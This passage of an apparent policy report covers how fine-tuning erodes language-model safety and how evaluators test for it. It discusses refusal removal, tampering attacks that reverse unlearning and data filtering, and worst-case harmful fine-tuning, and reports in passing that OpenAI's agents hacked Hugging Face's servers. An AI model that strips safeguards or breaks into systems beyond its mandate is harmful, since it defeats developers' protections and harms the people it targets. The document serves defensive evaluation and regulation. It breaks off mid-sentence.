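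A fine-tuned model needs its own test, because adding the average rise of 8 or 9 points to its parent's score can give a very inaccurate estimate. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 1,100 dangerous medical questions, on subjects such as covert poisoning and lethal drug interactions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. UltraMedical, a medical derivative of that model, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, while another medical derivative did so for only 4.8%.

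GPT-5-mini judged the answers and agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 200. Errors at that rate can't explain a rise to 61.2%, though they might explain the difference between 1.6% and 4.8%. Most of UltraMedical's unsafe answers contained concrete harmful guidance, which appeared in 47.5% of all its responses, compared with 1.5% of the parent's.

Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe can depend on which model is treated as the parent. Another medical derivative, Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B, was built from the version of Llama without safety training, and it answered unsafely 23.9% of the time, down from 59.7% for that parent. Li and colleagues credit the safety examples in its training data for the improvement. Compared with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered unsafely 1.6% of the time, the same model would appear to have become less safe.

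The ten derivatives that Behrouzi and colleagues tested allow a rough calculation of how well the average predicts a new case. The changes ran from a fall of 8.4 points, for a Russian-language model, to a rise of 32.3 points, for a model tuned for reasoning in Chinese. Their mean *x̄* is 9.3 points and their standard deviation *s* is 10.7. If a new derivative comes from the same population and the changes roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval for it is

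x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

With *n* = 10, *t* is 2.26, and the interval for the next derivative runs from about −16 to +35 points. The interval for the average is much narrower, from about 2 to 17 points. Ten derivatives are enough to suggest that fine-tuning usually makes a model easier to attack, but too few to reliably predict the size or direction of the change in the next one.

The subject of the fine-tuning data isn't enough to predict how much a model's safety will change. *SafeTune* (2026) covers 16 combinations of model and subject, with subjects including mathematics, law and medicine. In 15 of them, the fine-tuned model refused fewer harmful requests than its parent, but the size of the drop varied with both the model and the subject. The paper recommends measuring the safety of every model intended for deployment instead of inferring it from the subject of the training data.

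Descriptions of public models can also mislead. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public derivatives of two models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. A derivative whose makers had deliberately removed its refusals scored 1.9 points lower on safety than its parent, while one tuned to write code scored 3.1 points lower.

According to *Beyond SFT* (2025), training reasoning models on some collections of safety examples made them safer, while other collections had little effect or a negative one.

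### How small changes in set-up move the score

Scores become less steady after fine-tuning, which complicates the obvious approach of measuring each derivative. Fraser and colleagues saved 150 checkpoints of two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, and sent each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. They then varied details that most researchers would consider trivial.

One was the random seed, a number that controls chance events in training, such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, five copies of Llama-3.2-1B trained with the same data and settings but different seeds complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests. That difference, about 40 requests out of 440, is about as large as the average effects of fine-tuning in the two studies of attack success. The seed may not account for all of it, because the wording of the models' responses in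 this test was also partly random.

Another was temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 made the fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on average but made no clear difference to the Mistral models. Scores also varied between repeated tests of the same model with every setting fixed, and they generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for their parents. One model, asked twice to write an insult about Asian students, scolded the user the first time and produced xenophobic abuse the second.

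When repeated runs on one model give different scores, the differences are measurement error, which an evaluator can reduce by averaging several runs. Retesting won't remove the differences between models trained with different seeds, because those are real. If a company tests a fine-tuned model and then trains it again from the start on the same data with a new seed, the result is a new model whose safety score may differ from the first one's.

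The choice of what to count matters about as much. Some researchers count refusals, and others ask a judge whether the answer is harmful. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares these methods on 91,090 responses to harmful requests. The two methods gave different results for 9,653 responses, and in 92% of those cases the model had not explicitly refused but the judge rated its answer safe. Counting every non-refusal as harmful would have raised the overall measured rate of harm by about 9 percentage points.

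AI judges also disagree with each other. Han and Takahashi used three to sort responses into a few categories, and all three gave the same label to only 22.4% of about 276,000 items. The researchers used the majority label and found that relying on a single judge could reverse the measured effect of their safety repair.

A derivative that scores 5 points worse than its parent in one run, with one seed and one judge, may therefore be no less safe, though none of this casts doubt on a change as large as UltraMedical's.

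### When a worse model looks safer

To give a harmful answer, a model has to be willing to help and able to produce something useful. Fine-tuning can change both. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful requests to a parent model and to its derivative, and also gives each of them 100 harmless questions that need a written answer of similar difficulty:

| | Parent | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 70 | 50 |
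| Harmful requests answered usefully | 27 | 20 |
| Harmful requests answered with nonsense | 3 | 30 |
| Harmless questions answered correctly | 90 | 40 |

The derivative refuses less often than its parent, but it looks safer if the judge counts only useful harmful answers. Its rate of harm is then 20%, compared with the parent's 27%, entirely because it is less competent. If its maker restored its competence to 90% without changing its willingness, it would answer 45 of the 100 requests usefully. The last row of the table reveals the problem, because a model that has really become safer should still do well on harmless questions.

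A different judge might count nonsense as harmful because it isn't a refusal. The rates would then be 30% for the parent and 50% for the derivative, so the same answers would make the derivative look more dangerous.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this second error. The researchers fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks with answers that software could check, and tested them on 1,840 safety questions. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the most accurate version of Qwen-4B had a harmfulness rate of 48.7%, up from 27.0%. When the researchers examined the answers of one Qwen-4B model trained on this task, they found mostly single letters. The model had learned to reply "C", or something like it, to everything, and the judge had labelled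 many of those letters unsafe.

A test of the skill being trained would not have revealed this failure, because Qwen-4B's accuracy on the science questions rose from 78% to 87% while its replies to other questions became garbled. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to another language model, and is usually high for nonsense. Perplexity would detect garbled text but not fluent wrong answers, so the evaluator also needs a test of general ability.

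A model can also score better on safety by refusing too much. Fraser and colleagues point out that a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Han and Takahashi found a milder case, a public derivative of Qwen3-1.7B that scored 18.5 points higher on safety than the original. Its score for accepting harmless requests that sound suspicious fell from 46 to about 17 out of 100. Its general ability hardly changed, so detecting the excessive refusal required a separate test.

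Measuring both qualities can change which version a developer should choose. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-8B on school mathematics, then applied SafeLoRA, a technique that limits how far an adapter can move a model away from its safety training. The table shows the most accurate version with ordinary LoRA and two versions with SafeLoRA:

| Version of Llama-8B | Correct answers in mathematics | Harmful answers |
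|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, lowest harm | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, highest accuracy | 67.8% | 3.2% |

A developer who looked only at safety would pick the version with 2.5%, giving up 18 points of accuracy to improve safety by 0.7 points.

Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer can depend on the choice of safety questions. After training on mathematics, Llama-8B looked safer than its parent on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of unambiguously harmful requests from another benchmark. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that safety often fell early in training and then partly recovered, so the result depends on when the developer stops training.

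### Small open models and frontier models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. Wang and colleagues' largest model had 9 billion parameters, Behrouzi and colleagues' had 14 billion, and Li and colleagues' medical derivatives had at most 8 billion. Within this range, larger models were not obviously better protected. In Behrouzi and colleagues' study, all three derivatives with about 14 billion parameters became easier to attack, by 10 to 17 points.

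The largest models Han and Takahashi tested were four derivatives of one 27-billion-parameter model. On average, these scored 2.3 points lower than their parent on safety and 8.5 points lower on general ability. Four derivatives of an 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.4 points higher on safety but 8.4 points lower on refusing to help with hacking. These samples are too small to establish a trend with model size.

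Evidence on closed models is older and mixed. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Qi and others, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more harmful answers after training on ordinary questions and answers. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service in 2025, the tuned model complied with fewer harmful requests than the original. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service, and a safety evaluation was listed in the training log. Outsiders can't see what the service does, so this result doesn't show how fine-tuning alone would have affected the model. OpenAI also flagged the researchers' account over the benchmark's ten questions on political persuasion, so they had to leave those questions out.

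None of these studies fine-tuned a current frontier model. Their figures for small open models may overstate the risk for closed models, because a company that keeps its model closed can screen customers' training data and test the fine-tuned model before anyone uses it. The developer of an open-weight model near the frontier can't do either once people have downloaded it. It is more reasonable to expect that fine-tuning will accidentally make those models less safe, but the results from small models are little help in estimating by how much.

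## Testing before release for later fine-tuning

If a developer can't predict how fine-tuning will change a model, it can fine-tune copies before release and test those. This matters most for open-weight models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra calls it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from several such models. It also matters for a closed model if its developer lets customers fine-tune it, or if someone might steal its parameters.

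According to *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), few developers of open-weight models test them in ways that suit the risk. The paper proposes four evaluation practices and checks 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none.

### The steps of the test

1. Decide who might modify the model, and estimate what they could spend on computing, data and skilled staff.
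2. Choose the kinds of change. Ordinary fine-tuning covers accidents, removing refusals covers casual misuse, and training in a dangerous skill covers a determined expert.
3. Make the copies on secure computers, and try many training settings for each kind of change. A model can look robust because the tester chose a bad setting.
4. Measure both harm and general ability in every copy.
5. Report the most harmful copy that is still competent, and what it cost to make.

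Suppose a developer makes four copies of a model and tests them on a safe stand-in for a dangerous task:

| Version | Cost of the change | Stand-in task completed | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2% | 70% |
| Trained on ordinary customer data | $200 | 5% | 71% |
| Refusals removed | $300 | 30% | 69% |
| Refusals removed with harsher training | $300 | 12% | 35% |
| Refusals removed, then trained in the skill | $20,000 | 45% | 68% |

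The worst case is 30% for someone with $1,000 to spend and 45% for someone with $50,000. The harsher version's training damaged the model, so if the developer had made only that version, it might have wrongly concluded that removing refusals adds little danger.

### Predicting prompt attacks that nobody has tried

Testing modified copies may also reveal weaknesses in a model that nobody outside the company can modify. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the way engineers test a building under heavier loads than they expect it to carry. A model that withstands changes to its parameters should also withstand a clever prompt.

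The researchers tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, produced with eight unlearning methods. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case of dangerous biology. The researchers attacked each version in 11 ways, five using prompts and six altering the model's parameters or internal activity. They then measured how many multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology each attacked version answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25%.

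| Unlearning method | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge within 16 training steps, using 128 examples or fewer. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. TAR resisted fine-tuning best, but the model it produced scored only 1.2 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original, so few people would want to use it.

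The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a prompt attack it had kept secret from the researchers defending the models, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A fine-tuned copy therefore gives a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit.

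However, the gain from the best modification is a poor forecast of the gain from the best prompt. For representation rerouting, the best prompt gained 2 points and the best modification gained 40. Milder changes, such as fine-tuning on harmless text or deleting some parameters, tracked the success of prompt attacks more closely. When Che and colleagues added results from modified copies to a statistical model that predicts the worst prompt attack from other prompt attacks, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 and the variation explained rose from 59% to 69%, a useful but modest gain.

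Even this result may not carry over to other models. All 65 versions descend from one small model, and 64 of them are snapshots taken at eight points during each method's training, so they are far from 65 independent cases. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat their p-values as formal tests. The correlations were weaker for the institute's secret attack. In a separate experiment on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, the researchers found no clear evidence that results from modified copies correlated reliably with results from the five prompt attacks. They did correlate with results from a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation.

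### Searching for the worst case

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched more widely for the worst case in *TAMPERBENCH*. They attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways and tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, or 7,560 trials in all. An AI judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 on how compliant, specific and convincing they were. For each pairing, the researchers kept the most harmful copy of the model that had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning.

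Every model had at least one competent copy with a harm score above 0.74. The same attack was the worst for 14 of the 21 models, so a tester who ran only that one would have understated the danger of the other seven. Two larger models were also vulnerable in a smaller trial, where harmful fine-tuning raised the score to 0.86 for the one with 32 billion parameters and 0.93 for the one with 70 billion.

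Without the limit on lost ability, the search for the most harmful copy of Qwen3-8B produced one whose accuracy on the knowledge test had fallen from 59% to 18%. This copy scored high on harm but would probably have been little practical help to an attacker.

The knowledge test used only 560 questions, so a score of 45% has a standard error of about 2 points, and a tenth of that score is only 4.5 points. Some copies will therefore have passed or failed the limit by luck. The highest of 40 noisy harm scores also tends to be too high, although an evaluator can correct this by retesting the top-scoring copy on new questions. Neither error is likely to explain such high scores on all 21 models. But the harm score mostly measures willingness to help, and a small model can answer convincingly without knowing enough to be dangerous.

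Hossain and colleagues also show how much a safeguard's apparent durability depends on the strength of the attack used to test it. They applied a defence called Booster to Qwen3-8B and attacked it with at most 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful. After they tuned Booster's settings against this attack, it cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, every defended model in the same experiment scored at least 0.82. A developer who ran only the weak attack could accurately report a large improvement and still release a model that a stronger attack could make harmful.

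Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers introducing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

### OpenAI's test of its open-weight models

The best-known use of this method before a real release is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating a threat and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on contests in which it had to break into practice systems.

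OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test of whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach that level, even when fine-tuned with OpenAI's own training tools. The fine-tuned copies did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was also below the threshold.

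As with any red team, the testers' failure is good evidence only about attackers less capable than they are. Few attackers in 2025 could train a model as well as OpenAI, but later attackers can use better methods on the same parameters.

The other question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that on most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to open models' biological abilities. The comparison is reasonable for a single release, since blocking a model does little good if an equally capable one is already available. But if every developer compares its model with the last open one, many small increases can add up to a large one that nobody assessed. An absolute threshold, like the one in OpenAI's first question,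 guards against this.

It is now harder to argue that the strongest open models would be too weak to be dangerous even after fine-tuning. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 outperformed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software from scratch.

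A worst-case test also doesn't measure the benefits of releasing a model. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified its work as an attack. Whoever decides whether to release a model has to weigh such uses separately.

### How long filtered training data protects a model

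If a model might be dangerous without its safeguards, the developer needs safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The most durable so far is data filtering, which removes dangerous material before pretraining so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that language models trained on filtered text withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, hundreds of times as many as Che and colleagues needed to reverse unlearning.

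Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a training run of that length costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable data. A count of training steps can therefore sound reassuring even when the attack is cheap, so evaluators should also report durability in money and staff time.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering out the viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly changed their performance on others. The effect grew with model size,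 and in the largest model the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins fell by 0.124.

Fine-tuning on the missing data then restored the lost performance at every size. An ability counted as recovered only when the filtered model matched an unfiltered one of the same size. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model. By the same measure, it cost about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters. The cost rose three- to sixfold as the model grew about 4.6-fold.

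Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it grew in proportion to model size, it would be about $8,000 for a model 100 times larger than their largest, which would stop a hobbyist but not an organised group. Their figures exclude the work of finding and preparing the data, which is mostly public for proteins but may not be for other subjects. On the other hand, they tried only one kind of fine-tuning, and a cheaper attack may exist. They also trained each model only once, and their tests measure skill with viral proteins, which is only loosely related to the ability to cause harm.

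AISI summarises the result as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". That is generous, given that the researchers reversed the safeguard for less than $80. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) describes an earlier, worse result for Evo 2, an open model of DNA whose developers had removed human-infecting viruses from its training data. After 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on one H100, the model showed an ability that the filter was meant to prevent. But nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without filtering, so this experiment can't show whether fine-tuning restored all of the lost ability or only part.

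### What a fine-tuning curve reveals

All these tests measure a few points on a model's fine-tuning curve, which shows how performance rises with the amount of training. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Je and Raffel, 2025) plots such curves for 30 harmless tasks in subjects such as law, medicine and finance, using copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on between 50 and 5,000 examples of each task. Accuracy jumped after 50 examples on some tasks, but on others it barely moved at first and then rose sharply. The model's score before training didn't predict which would happen, so a low score doesn't show that the model would need a lot of training to learn a skill.

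A steep rise in performance after a few dozen training examples suggests that the model already had the skill, because so few examples contain too little information to teach a complicated one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* supports this by limiting the number of parameters that training can change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Changing so few parameters can't add much new knowledge, but it can be enough to bring out what the model already knows.

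Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much the training taught. Before the model trains on each new example, the evaluator records its loss, here the number of bits of surprise at the correct answer. Adding these losses over *n* examples and subtracting what the finished model would have needed gives the excess description length:

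EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here *ℓᵢ* is the loss on example *i* just before the model trains on it, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose two models train on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Both start by guessing among four answers, which gives a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.5 bits per question. The first model improves abruptly after 20 questions. Its losses add up to 20 × 2 + 980 × 0.5 = 530 bits, and subtracting the final loss over all 1,000 questions (1,000 × 0.5 = 500 bits) leaves an EDL of 30 bits. The second improves only after 600 questions, so its losses add up to 1,400 bits and its EDL is 900 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the first needed far less information and probably had the skill already.

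A low EDL can also mean that the model learned nothing. If the answers in the training data are random, EDL is about zero, so the evaluator has to check that the final score improved. A model may also improve quickly because it has learned the answer format, such as replying with a single letter, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. EDL also changes with the training procedure, so evaluators should use the same procedure when comparing models. The paper gives no threshold, in bits, for distinguishing between bringing out a skill and teaching one, and its examples are simplified mathematical models. For now, EDL is better for comparing two skills or two models than for deciding whether one model is safe.

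Drawing a full curve requires many labelled examples and several training runs. Je and Raffel estimate it from 32 labelled examples without any fine-tuning. They choose examples on which the model is least confident and calculate the direction in which each would push the model's parameters. If the directions agree, the model will probably learn the task quickly. From this agreement they predict *A*, the area under the curve, where 1 means that the model reaches its best score almost immediately. They then assume the curve has the form

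f(x) = x^p, where p = (1 − A)/A

Here *x* is the amount of data on a logarithmic scale and *f* is the share of the possible improvement, both running from 0 to 1.

Their average error in *A* was 0.086, compared with 0.133 for a prediction based on the model's confidence alone. This error still matters. If *A* is 0.5 and the scale runs from 1 to 5,000 examples, the model needs about 910 examples to achieve 80% of the possible improvement. With an error of 0.086 either way, the estimate could range from about 500 to 1,440.

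The method also takes more work than testing 32 examples. Je and Raffel first had to draw full curves for other tasks to learn how agreement relates to *A*, and the relationship differs between model families. The estimate gets worse when 5,000 examples aren't enough for the model to reach human performance, as on one exam covering 57 subjects. Nobody has shown that the method works for dangerous skills. An evaluator could use it to decide which skills to investigate first, then fine-tune the model on those to measure how much it improves.

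### How the criteria change

| Criterion | Change in weight when others may modify the model |
|---|---|
| Strength of evidence | A clean result on the original model counts for less, and a failed attempt to make a copy dangerous counts for more |
| Validity | Matters more, because a copy can score high on harm and be too incompetent to help anyone |
| Coverage | Must include kinds of modification as well as harms, users and languages |
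| Scalability | Matters more, because each kind of change and each setting adds another copy to test |
| Learning curve | The fine-tuning curve becomes as important as the capability curve |
| Ability to find known faults | Matters more, because a tester who can't recover a deliberately hidden skill may miss a real one |
| Access required | No longer a reason to prefer methods that need little access, since prompts alone can't cover later changes |
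| Survival under modification | Becomes the main criterion for any safeguard |

Outside evaluators have trouble getting access to an open-weight model only before its release. They can do all this work afterwards, but by then their findings can't prevent the release.

When people can fine-tune a model after release, its refusal rate matters much less and its underlying capability matters more, which can reverse a choice between two models. Suppose Model A refuses 99% of harmful requests but completes 40% of the tasks when it doesn't refuse, while Model B refuses 80% and completes 10%. If people can use the models only through a company's website, A completes 0.4% of harmful requests and B completes 2%, so A is safer. Once people can remove the refusals, A completes 40% and B completes 10%, so B is safer. An uplift trial for an open-weight release should therefore use a copy of the model without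 refusals, preferably one that the testers have also trained in the relevant skill.

The tester's budget has to match the budget of whoever might later modify the model. For an open-weight model, the comparison should include time, since people can keep working on the model for years. It should also account for sharing, because if one well-funded group removes a safeguard and publishes the result, everyone else can download the modified copy for free. Testers of an open-weight model should therefore match the budget of the richest group likely to publish its work, even if the developer is mainly worried about lone amateurs.

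## Deciding when a modified model needs a new evaluation

Before release, a developer can test a few modified copies of a model to estimate what fine-tuning might do. After release, other people make derivatives the developer never tested, and the developer keeps updating the model too. Nobody can fully evaluate every version, so developers and regulators need a trigger, a condition that requires a new evaluation.

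### Possible triggers

The easiest trigger to administer is the amount of compute used to modify the model. A company can estimate it before training starts, and a regulator can check it against records. However, compute doesn't measure how much the modification affects the model.

Retesting after a fixed time is useful even for an unmodified model, because people find better ways to use it, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo with Naptime. But a model changed the day after its annual test could go unexamined for a year. Some early safety frameworks based retesting on both time and compute. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing adjusted for better training methods), or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google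 DeepMind aimed to test after a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

A measured jump in capability is a more relevant reason to re-evaluate a model, but finding one requires testing the model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission, describes two ways to measure the change. One is to score the original and modified models in four broad domains and add up the differences. The other is to compare their answers question by question. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the broad scores for deciding whether a modified model is a new one, but these scores alone are a poor basis for deciding whether it needs a new safety evaluation. A copy modified to stop refusing harmful requests can have the same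 abilities as the original and be much more dangerous. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's risk can change in this way, but leave measuring such changes to future work.

Developers should compare each update with the last fully evaluated version, not with the previous update, whichever measure they use. Otherwise, ten updates that each lower the refusal rate by 2 percentage points could lower it by 20 points without triggering a new evaluation.

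A new use can make an old evaluation irrelevant even if the model's parameters stay the same. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, contrast a model that writes a humorous birthday poem with the same kind of model giving mental health advice. For high-risk AI systems, the EU's AI Act already counts an unforeseen change as a "substantial modification" if it alters the system's intended purpose. This test works for finished products, but a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose.

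The strictest rule would require a new evaluation after any change. Developers couldn't avoid it by keeping changes just below a threshold, but it would include changes that can't affect behaviour, such as storing the model in a different file format. Even a rule limited to changes that can affect behaviour would cover thousands of harmless modified models, so it is practical only if the required test is inexpensive to run.

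### What the laws require

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models). The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

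A modifier who doesn't know how many operations it took to train the original model, and can't estimate the number, uses a fallback threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is in the systemic-risk class, or a third of 10²³ if it isn't. The fallback can be much stricter. If the original took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for becoming a provider is 10²⁶ for a modifier who knows this, but about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 30 times lower, for one who has to use the fallback.

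A modifier who crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. For other models, the modifier mainly has to document the change and the new training data.

The threshold doesn't apply to developers who modify their own models. The European Commission treats all of a developer's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle. For a systemic-risk model, the developer must assess risks continuously, and may do more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions.

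The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 that enforcement can include fines. They leave some doubt about whether a small change with a large effect makes the modifier a provider. A modification that used little compute but greatly increased systemic risk would meet the guidelines' general rule but not their compute criterion. The Commission's *General FAQ* is narrower, stating that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

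California and New York apply their rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any fine-tuning by the developer. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

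The California Legislature did not define "substantially modified" but requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a model qualifies. A large developer breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about following its framework, but it may choose a lenient criterion and follow it honestly. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the reports, but they don't have to write a framework, so they don't have to state a criterion.

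New York's RAISE Act has almost the same wording on modified models. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the act, requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the question. The governor signed the bill on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

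Neither state law does much about derivatives made by outsiders. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, states that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers under the New York act. Both laws define a frontier developer by how much computing it used in training, so someone who fine-tunes another company's open-weight model with little computing is probably exempt too. If an incident follows an outsider's modification of a model, the New York governor's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces, allows the original developer to describe the limits of what it knows in its report.

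### Large effects from small changes

The compute trigger can miss fine-tuning that restores dangerous knowledge to a model. The EU threshold is a third of the original model's training compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so ordinary fine-tuning of the same model would need about a third of the original data to reach the threshold. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 5 trillion tokens. Che and colleagues restored dangerous knowledge to models with 128 examples or fewer. At 1,000 tokens an example, that is at most 128,000 tokens, about one 40-millionth of the threshold.

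Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows where to set it. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that limits how much a model's behaviour can change after a given amount of fine-tuning, and doubt anyone will develop one soon. They propose experiments to test how well compute, data and similar measures predict changes in behaviour.

The Commission chose the threshold to decide who should have a provider's duties, rather than when to retest a model. It reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk. That reasoning is sensible, but it leaves the original provider to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, using the tests it ran on modified copies before release.

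Hacker and Holweg suggest combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured review of the new or greater risks that a change might bring. The review would catch a small modification with an obvious danger, such as training on virology, but would help less with unintended dangers. The makers of UltraMedical probably didn't expect their medical model to give unsafe answers to 61% of dangerous medical questions. A short test would have warned them, whereas a review might not have.

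### A two-stage retest

The Frontier Model Forum describes a relative capability assessment for new models, which also suits modified models as a first stage before more intensive tests. It can support a release even if the new model is no weaker than the old one, provided the new model will have the same safeguards that made the old one safe. Fine-tuning may have weakened those safeguards, so the first stage has to test them as well as the modified model's capabilities.

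For a derivative, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Check what changed. If the model's behaviour can't have changed and its use is the same, the old results stand until the next periodic test.
2. Skip the screen and go to a full evaluation if the modifier removed refusals on purpose, trained the model in a dangerous subject, used more compute than the legal threshold, or plans a new high-stakes use.
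3. Otherwise, run the parent and the derivative on the same items, with the same settings and the same judge. Include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound suspicious, questions about dangerous knowledge and a test of general ability.
4. Fail the derivative if it gives clearly more harmful answers or knows clearly more about dangerous subjects. Also fail it if its general ability has dropped so far that its safety score means little.
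5. Give a derivative that fails the same full evaluation as its parent, including red teaming and agent tasks.

The screen needs several sets of questions because a derivative can improve on one and get worse on another. Han and Takahashi found that, on general harmful requests, public fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct ranged from 14 points less safe than the parent to 6 points safer. The least safe of these was 30 points less safe than the parent on requests for help with hacking. Another was 2 points less safe on general harmful requests but 16 points safer on hacking requests.

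### How many prompts the screen needs

Suppose the parent answers a share *p*₁ of harmful requests and the derivative a share *p*₂. The evaluator wants 80% power at the 5% level, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of prompts per model is approximately

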